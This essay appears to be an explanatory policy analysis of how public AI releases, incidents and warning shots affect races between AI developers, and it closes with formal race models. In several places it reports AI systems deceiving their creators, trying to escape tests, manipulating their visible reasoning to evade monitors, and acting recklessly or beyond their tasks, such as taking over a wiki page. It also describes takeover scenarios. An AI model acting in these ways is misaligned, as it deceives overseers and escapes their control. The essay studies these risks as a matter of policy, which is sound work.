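# Public AI incidents and capability demonstrations: do they make AI races easier or harder to manage?

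## What outsiders can see of AI development, and what they cannot

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. They compete with one another, and politicians in Washington increasingly describe the competition as one between countries. Nearly all of the work happens inside the companies. Everyone else learns about it when a company releases a model or publishes a result (a capability demonstration), or when an AI system causes harm or comes close to it (an incident). A warning shot is an incident or demonstration alarming enough to change what the public or governments will do, without being a catastrophe. People who study AI policy disagree about whether incidents and demonstrations calm the competition or intensify it,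 and much depends on what is revealed and who learns of it.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so that it learns general patterns. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Next, they turn the model into a product by adding features such as web access and filters for harmful requests. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updates.

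Deployment is the stage that matters most to outsiders, and it often happens in steps. Usually the developer's own staff use the model first, including for AI research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and think some may never be released. In a restricted release, the company gives the model to chosen partners or customers. A public release opens it to anyone who signs up or, if the model is open-weight, to anyone who downloads the trained parameters. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after release.

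Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that a company can use a model internally for weeks before announcing it, and for months without releasing it to the public. According to *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, to make sure it would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic officially announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It opened the model to eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations, only for defensive security work, and many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. At the start of July, more than four months after internal use began, the general public still could not use it.

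*System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two forms of a newer model that Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners and released Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to the public. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead. Ordinary users therefore got something close to Anthropic's best model for most purposes, but the previous generation for cybersecurity. This means the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model in use inside a developer and the best one the public can use, varies by task and can be much wider for writing exploits than for writing essays.

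Safety work and government action can both lengthen the interval before the public gets access to a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the Fable 5 launch. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

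Companies also have a commercial motive for secrecy. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that a model that can do the work of engineers and researchers is worth more to its owner if competitors cannot use it. But competition also encourages release, because a company that holds back a finished model loses sales to those that do not. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the safety group Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris thinks the pressure to release has mostly been stronger. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the advance behind its o1 model secret for about ten months. Shlegeris doubts that a company could wait that long now, unless it was so far ahead that it no longer feared being overtaken.

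Nobody outside AI companies has good measurements of how far public knowledge lags behind internal capabilities. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) offers a guess that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced. Shlegeris's own figure of 2.5 months is for how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to match what an employee knows. The figure would presumably be larger for most members of the public, who don't hear as much industry gossip as Shlegeris does.

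### What comes out

AI progress "becoming public" can mean at least four different things, which often happen separately.

The least that outsiders can learn about a capability is that it exists. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it did not plan to release the model for months. Competitors learned very little except that such a result was possible.

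Companies guard their methods more closely than their results. OpenAI at first kept quiet about how it trained models to reason step by step, a method that mattered a great deal for later AI development. Such secrets do not seem to last. Shlegeris notes that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a modest distance despite being developed with less computing power, and that they reveal much about how training works. The comparison makes open-weight models look somewhat more impressive than they are, since some of their strength probably comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

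Anyone with access to a model can test the developer's claims, find flaws nobody inside noticed, and use the model for their own work. They can also distill it by training another model on its answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy. Fable 5 came with filters against distillation and against requests for help building rival frontier models.

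Finally, outsiders can learn of a failure, such as a model misbehaving or somebody getting past its safeguards. Some failures happen outside the developer, like the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Others are known only inside the company until it chooses to describe them, as Anthropic did with reckless actions by early versions of Mythos Preview. A failure can be a poor guide to a model's capability. The export controls of June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including one from Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it holds, the episode revealed a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and almost nothing about how far ahead of other models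 it was.

Much about AI development never becomes public in any of these ways. Test scores, for example, don't reveal how companies train models to behave well or how their leaders respond to evidence of trouble, which Shlegeris ranks as the most important things that insiders know and outsiders do not.

### Who hears it

What outsiders can see of AI development depends on who they are as well as on the type of information. Regulators and other officials can demand answers or receive private briefings. The general public sees products and news stories. Rival companies have the expertise to interpret small hints, and their employees talk to friends at other firms. Rival states can gather information through their intelligence services.

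Different audiences learned different things from the Mythos Preview announcement. Officials in Washington already knew much of it, because Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with them and government organisations had tested it. The public learned that an AI model had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, and that they would not be allowed to try it. Rival companies got test scores to aim for, and two of them, Google and Microsoft, also got access to the model as launch partners, though only for security work. The governments in Beijing and Moscow learned that an American company had a powerful tool for breaking into software that their own ministries probably run. The announcement also listed China and Russia among the sources of state-sponsored cyberattacks and said that the United States and its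 allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Different audiences learn about AI development in no predictable order. Rivals can learn what a company hides from the public through rumours or spying. AI Frontiers recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. Secrecy may well work best against the people least able to get around it, who are usually voters.

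### What an AI race is, and what managing one would mean

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain by reaching a capability first and are tempted to give up safety for speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a similar idea and applies it to firms, laboratories and states. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) hold that a race also needs a clearly defined goal, and observe that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. The goal they have in mind is AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead that no rival could answer. If AI never provides such an advantage, competitors have much less reason to fear coming second.

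The looser definition is more useful here, since companies will cut corners for a few months of market lead whether or not there is a finish line. But the stricter one is a reminder that a race depends partly on what the parties believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that many Americans already talk as though they were racing China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while China does not yet appear determined to build it. What each country sees of the other's AI development could change that.

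A race becomes easier to manage if any of the following happens:

- Developers or states slow down, or accept limits on what they build or how they use it.
- They reach agreements, and each party can check that the others are keeping them.
- Precautions improve faster than the danger grows, even if nobody slows down.

The last of these is easy to claim but hard to establish. Anthropic put far more people on safeguards before launching Fable 5, but the underlying model was also the most capable it had ever trained, and extra safety effort has to be judged against the capabilities it must contain.

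More regulation is not on the list because a law can bind a company without slowing it, and a company can hold back when no law requires it to. American politicians often speak as if regulation and racing were opposites. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how they use the race with China as a reason to keep rules light. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing by arguing that the way to win was to out-innovate China, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. But California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model to the public, and a company can comply while training its next model as fast as it likes. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* makes a similar point about the controls on Fable 5, which delayed its release but not the development of AI.

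### Three effects of visibility

Visibility can affect a race in three ways, and a single event may help in one and hurt in another.

Public knowledge of an AI capability can create political will to act, because people do not demand precautions against a capability they have never heard of. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), the evaluation group METR argued that companies developing powerful models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent, and that people need to know what is coming to prepare or have a say. However, the will to act is not always a will to slow down. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview presented the same frightening capability as a reason for caution and as a reason for America to stay ahead.

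Visibility also gives each party a rough idea of a rival's position. Unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what models can do are imprecise and often misleading. A public model shows only the minimum its developer can do. In early March 2026, for example, the public had Claude Opus 4.6 while Anthropic's own staff were using a much stronger model. Better information may set off pursuit, in which a rival speeds up its own work after learning of another's progress. It may also reveal that a feared competitor is further behind than anyone thought.

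Releases and incidents do very little to help outsiders check whether a developer is holding back. A new model proves that its maker kept going, but a company that releases nothing may still be developing stronger models. Between 24 February and 7 April 2026, an outsider could not have known from Anthropic's product releases alone whether the company had paused work on stronger models or was already using one. Checking a promise to hold back takes deliberate monitoring, which carries its own risk. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that must reveal where its bases are to prove that it has placed no weapon of a certain kind there. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored.

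*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size in advance. Monitors would want to know how many chips each data centre holds, how the chips connect and how busy they are. From the same records, they could work out how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work. Even this agreement, which asks only for warning and not a cap on capability, could expose that information. If the detection lag, the time between one party stopping or slowing and its rival finding out, is long, a party that holds back gets no credit for it while the decision still matters. Slow detection of cheating is worse, because a monitor who discovers a forbidden training run after the model is finished and copied is too late to prevent it.

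## The arguments for and against letting dangers show in public

Releases and incidents do little to help anyone check that a rival is holding back. People who want AI's dangers to show in public therefore rest their case mostly on political will and better precautions. Few of them hold every part of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies will go on building more capable models whether or not outsiders can see them. Almost everyone in the debate takes this for granted, at least until governments intervene.
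2. Developers cannot find every danger by testing a model themselves, because some dangers appear only when many people use it. OpenAI has long argued this.
3. People and governments adapt better, and write better rules, if they meet weak models before strong ones. This is also OpenAI's position.
4. The models that matter most are the ones developers use to build their successors, so outsiders need to know about them early. METR and *Beware delaying public deployment* defend versions of this step.
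5. Once people see the danger, they will press companies and governments to slow down or accept limits. Some safety advocates count on this, and others think it is a fantasy.

The race could still speed up even if the first four steps are all true. Only the fifth links visible dangers to restraint, and it is the most disputed.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI's policy began in 2019, when it built GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and worried that people would use it for things like phishing emails. It released the model in stages, saw no significant misuse, and then published the full model. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, which made misuse easier to deal with. OpenAI (2024) told a US government consultation that selling access also helped pay for its research. After two years of providing access this way, OpenAI reported that misuse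 often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* turned this experience into a general argument. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted a gradual transition to AGI, so that people and policymakers would have time to understand the technology, try it and regulate it while the stakes were fairly low. It hoped to avoid giving the world only "one shot to get it right". In April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that first-hand experience had helped to bring people into the debate about AI.

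OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if releases came to do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race". It did not explain how anyone would recognise when that had happened.

These arguments depend largely on whether AI improves steadily or in sudden leaps, as OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledged in 2025. If a single leap separates harmless models from world-changing ones, it makes sense to treat today's models with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI now thinks progress is steady, in which case developers can learn from each model how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

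The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that the company was not following its own argument. A developer that wanted society to adapt would release a model and wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Over roughly the same period, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected the change was an overreaction, but if the new estimate was right, safety researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

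The pace has not eased since. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, little more than two months after the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that customers would get access to GPT-5.6 one by one under that request.

OpenAI's recent statements keep the policy of gradual release but ask for more. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability", but adds that this is not the company's only safety strategy. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, openness about incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the companies. Before June, AI agents contributed less work than humans in OpenAI's research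 organisation, but in mid-August they contributed 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, a change that no product release would have revealed.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for restraint in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside the company. But only days earlier, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's leaders released it even though they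 knew more about the danger than any outsider could and had paused some training that summer.

This counts against the idea that seeing a danger is enough to make a competitor stop. OpenAI's leaders seem to agree that it isn't enough. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

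### The gap between internal and public models

OpenAI's original argument was about products, but a model can shape the future before it becomes one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, starts from the fear that an AI system will take over, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a few people. Suppose a company lets its staff use a new model for AI research, and the model helps to build a stronger successor. The new model then helps to determine the successor's goals inside the company, where no outsider is watching. If the successor is powerful enough to take over once it is public, testing it just before release comes after this decisive step.

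A last-minute test could also fail in several ways. A very capable model might behave well because it recognised the test, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. The company might release the model anyway because it was so useful and competitors were so close. The model could also escape or be stolen. The essay illustrates the timing with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one AI system fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with the wrong goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. Humanity dies in 2030, long after anyone could have intervened. In the scenario, the public sees models that are months out of date, which is part of the reason nobody acts effectively.

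The author therefore advises against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. Delaying only public release widens the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. It leaves voters and officials judging AI by the weaker models, keeps power in fewer hands, and deprives outside safety researchers of the best tools. Releasing a model only to chosen partners misses most of the benefits of public release. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos Preview to the public soon after training it. Ideally, in the author's view, companies would publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, which is the reverse of current practice.

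For the same reason, the author is wary of some popular safety laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all impose duties that could delay a release. Making companies liable for substantial harm could also delay releases, and might not restrict internal use because such use does not cause harm directly.

Data from OpenAI suggest that slowing a company down is harder than restricting one of its models. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent across the training workloads it analysed, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. The essay recommends this kind of limit on internal use, but researchers mostly moved to other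 work, so a slowdown would have to cover all of a company's computing power.

The author concedes that delaying release probably does reduce misuse in the short term, especially for the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Over the next one to five years the effect is less clear, because early release also shows people what to defend against and lets more of them work on defences. The author also considers never releasing the most capable models, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. This might work, but it would be expensive and need great discipline, and if the public models ever jumped forward, society would be less prepared than if it had seen steady improvement.

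The downside that matters most for racing is that other developers can distil a released model or use it to automate their own research. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside", because it brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage, but guesses that the benefits are larger. The author is mainly worried about takeover, however. For someone mainly worried about racing, the downside could easily outweigh the benefits, since a leader with a smaller advantage has less time to be cautious before a rival overtakes it.

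The author also concedes that delaying release could be a first step towards slowing development, but says that supporters of delay should then admit, at least to themselves, that this is their aim. One reader replied that the essay's natural conclusion was to delay development and internal use, and guessed that a takeover was much more likely to start with models used internally.

METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release comes too late. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The risk of theft remains even if the company stops using the model. METR therefore wanted companies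 to forecast what a model will be able to do, test it for dangerous capabilities before their staff use it widely, and protect whistleblowers.

METR and the essay disagree about whether outsiders need to use a model or only to know what it can do. METR asked for disclosure, not release, and compared this to security researchers reporting a software flaw without immediately making it public. In its example, people who know that AI can produce photorealistic images can be suspicious of such images even if they have never used the tool. The essay argues that people grasp what a model can do only when they use it.

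Disclosure gives rivals much less to copy, but companies decide what to disclose. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme and six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Kahn, evidence had emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Proposals to give outsiders access to internal models are partly a response to this problem.

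### What rivals and investors gain

Rivals learn from a public release what is possible, and often get a tool for achieving it. Alexander saw little sign that OpenAI's early releases had won it a lasting lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small startups had Stable Diffusion and Midjourney within months of its image generator, DALL-E. He concluded that the research had "just moved everyone forward together".

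But rivals that catch up quickly after a release may already have been working on the same ideas, or may have heard of them through rumours or spying. Filters against distillation, if they work, also limit what rivals can take from a released model. The objection is strongest against releasing a model with few restrictions and weakest against publishing an account of an incident, from which a competitor may learn almost nothing about how to build anything.

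The money that a release brings in is harder to contain. A successful product attracts revenue and investors, which pay for more computing power, and Pachocki describes computing power as the main driver of progress. Competitors then have to spend more to keep up. Defenders of release can reply that the same revenue pays for safety work, as OpenAI said of GPT-3. Companies also do not need a public product to start spending. Around 2017, three years before it sold its first product, OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned. Still, the industry probably would not have grown as fast without ChatGPT's customers.

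Even a warning about AI's dangers can attract investment. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau's cynical suggestion that AI companies talk about danger because it makes them sound exciting without seeming to boast. Whatever the companies' motives, an investor who reads that a model is frighteningly good at hacking also learns that it is good at writing software.

### Whether a warning shot leads to action

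Some people make what Alexander calls the fire alarm argument. They hope that once an AI system does something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, everyone will agree that AI is dangerous, talented people will turn to safety research, and the leading companies will find it easier to agree on a truce. On this view, it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, so building scary models sooner could even be good if it left more time between the first scare and the real danger. Alexander doubted this, because the plan works only if governments respond sensibly and companies that raced until the alarm then behave well.

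The campaigner Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks most such warnings would go unheeded. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines, decides some patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have made up their minds or lost interest. Others might argue about whether the patients should have been on life support at all.

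Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She knew enough about language and computing to be shocked when a machine held a conversation. She left her job to campaign for a pause, but most people who tried ChatGPT did not react this way.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI companies could respond that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Pachocki already says something similar, that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to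 defend against other AI, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Repeated incidents may also dull the response. Yudkowsky and Soares recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and most people paid little attention. The writer Gwern, quoted in the comments under Elmore's essay, explains that near misses are easy to dismiss because nothing terrible happened, so anyone who wants to carry on can treat them as evidence of safety. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and the threats became a joke.

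Some evidence points the other way. Another commenter, Stefan Torges, notes that political scientists have a fairly well-supported theory in which long periods of stability end in sudden shocks, and that ChatGPT set off a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if a much weaker AI caused the disaster. They point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. But they add that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought a laboratory leak was possible.

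The two camps agree more than they appear to. Torges thinks that using a shock well takes a lot of groundwork, which is also Elmore's main point. They differ mostly over what happens if nobody has prepared. The sceptics object to people doing nothing now because they expect a disaster to persuade others later. None of them argues for hiding incidents.

The worst failure might have no visible precursor. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people might think it applied only to weak systems. OpenAI, by contrast, argues that progress is steady enough for us to learn about each model from the one before it. But models could improve steadily while their failures became harder to see. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is losing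 its ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, partly because newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without it.

Accidents might also be useful without changing anyone's politics. On this view, they mainly help engineers, who can study a real failure in detail and work out how to prevent the next one. Governments wanted safe aircraft before investigators studied crashes, but nobody could have learned everything about how planes fail from theory alone. If AI is similar, visible incidents could make a race safer without slowing it down.

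Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI is similar. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable wiring fault and redesigned the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. Pachocki concedes much of this when he writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training. But the comparison is a little too bleak, because many AI failures involve ordinary software around the model. A company that learns how its agents got out of a test environment can fix the environment without learning why they tried.

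### Which claims evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about values. METR defends the public's right to know, and that right would hold even if knowing changed nothing. Most of the other claims are empirical, although a few are hard to test in time.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Public use reveals dangers that developers miss | A comparison of the failures users find after a release with those the developer had already recorded |
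| Early experience of AI leads to better rules | Laws and safety spending before and after major releases, and how much of the change lasts |
| Delaying a release does not slow development | A company's total computing power for research during a delay, including work on other models |
| Release helps rivals catch up | The time rivals take to match released models, compared with results that a developer announced but kept to itself |
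| Commercial success speeds up the race | Changes in investment and chip purchases after a successful launch, both at the developer and at its rivals |
| People get used to incidents | Repeated surveys after incidents of similar severity |
| People blame the wrong cause | First news reports and public opinion, compared with what investigators later find |
| Warning shots produce restraint, not pursuit | What companies and governments do in the months after an incident, compared with what they had already planned |
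| The worst failures have no visible precursor | Whether serious misbehaviour in new models appeared in milder form in older ones; the final case is one that nobody could study in advance |

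## Formal models: what happens when rivals can see each other's progress or restraint

Nobody can run the AI race once in the open and once in secret, so economists and political scientists have modeled simplified races as mathematical games and worked out what rational players would do. In some of these games, players may know how capable their rivals are. In others, a player can stop, and much of the outcome depends on how soon its rival notices. The games bear on two of the three effects of visibility, knowing how far ahead a rival is and checking that it has held back. They can't settle whether visible dangers create political will, because none of them includes voters or regulators.

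Researchers solve such games by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be terrible for every player.

### Seeing how capable a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

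Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses a safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, and that is then the laggard's chance of building a successful AI. If the laggard gives way, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − enmity) × s to the laggard. Overtaking pays only if

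s − 0.2 > (1 − enmity) × s, or, after rearranging, s > 0.2 / enmity.

The leader therefore sets its safety at 0.2 divided by enmity, the highest level that does not tempt the laggard to overtake. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3. It would prefer that roughly 30 per cent chance of success to defeat, which it considers no better than disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The laggard then has no reason to overtake, because it expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or gives way. With this lead, the leader can choose complete safety without being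 overtaken only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

News of a rival's progress can therefore help or hurt, depending on the gap it reveals. A leader with an enmity of 1 that discovers its lead is 0.8 rather than 0.2 can be four times as safe. A release that shows a rival close behind has the opposite effect.

Armstrong and colleagues compared public information with two alternatives. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, it does not know even that. They assumed that each team's capability could fall anywhere between zero and some maximum with equal probability. A higher maximum makes capability matter more, because cutting corners can never add more than 1 to a team's score. For two teams, their formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

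| Enmity | Maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that does not know whether it is ahead has a good reason not to cut corners, because half the time it would have won anyway and cutting corners would only make its victory more dangerous. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Such ignorance is hard to imagine at a company in 2026 whose staff use its best model every day, so the realistic comparison for today's developers is between private and public information.

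Neither public nor private information is always safer. With private information, a team cuts corners when its own capability is low, because it suspects it is behind. It wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes rarer as the range of possible capabilities widens. With public information, the danger comes from close races, including those between two strong teams, and close races do not become rare as quickly. Public information is more dangerous when capability matters much more than corner-cutting, but it can be safer when corner-cutting could decide the race and enmity is moderate. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, although their headline conclusion is that the danger increases as teams know more about each other.

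### How much a small lead matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a team can be ahead and still lose through bad luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the game and applied it to two states racing for a dangerous military technology. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead in performance (capability minus safety) raises a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of zero, each state has an even chance. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6, and 98 per cent if it is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees a win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a version of the same common formula to study whether countries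 would accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. States may discover that they are far apart, in which case the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. Or they may discover that they are close, and cut safety drastically to win.

Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. If luck plays a large part, even a state in a close race gains little by cutting corners, and disclosure mainly calms states that are far apart. If small leads are decisive, close rivals have a strong reason to give up safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

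Decisiveness affects the states' behavior so strongly in the public case because a leader that knows its lead gives it up for safety until the two states are almost level in performance. In a nearly level race, a little extra performance matters a great deal if the race is decisive and hardly at all if it is not. Both states therefore quickly become careful when the race becomes less decisive and luck matters more. With private information, the eventual winner and loser usually end up further apart in performance, so the same change in decisiveness affects their behavior less.

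The switch at 6 is gradual. For the same enmity and range of capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a chance of disaster just under 50 per cent with either private or public information, so openness again adds almost no risk at the extreme. Enmity and decisiveness can matter more than what rivals know about each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the decisiveness of a technology race, such as the one in AI, to be low while researchers are searching for something new and high once they are improving a technology that already works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it spent far more to finish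 the work quickly.

AI in 2026 looks more like 1942 in one respect. If computing power is the main driver of progress, as OpenAI's chief scientist believes, developers can roughly predict what they will gain from more of it. But companies' leads have so far brought them little lasting advantage. Scott Alexander observed that competitors matched OpenAI's early models within months. Perhaps no release so far has come close to a finish line. If automated AI research lets a small lead grow into a large one, the race would become more decisive, the stakes would rise, and revealing that the contest is close would become more dangerous.

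Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against assuming that this had already happened. They called the excitement over large language models an example of hype, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Their caution was reasonable in 2023, but it is much less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents do more of its research work than its employees do.

Their model also covers the case where the loser's precautions affect the risk of an accident. In a real race, both sides test dangerous systems along the way, and either could have an accident. Each state's precautions then slow only itself but protect its rival too, so both states take fewer. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know about each other. This version is probably closer to the situation of AI companies, several of which already run powerful models internally.

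### Seeing a rival stop

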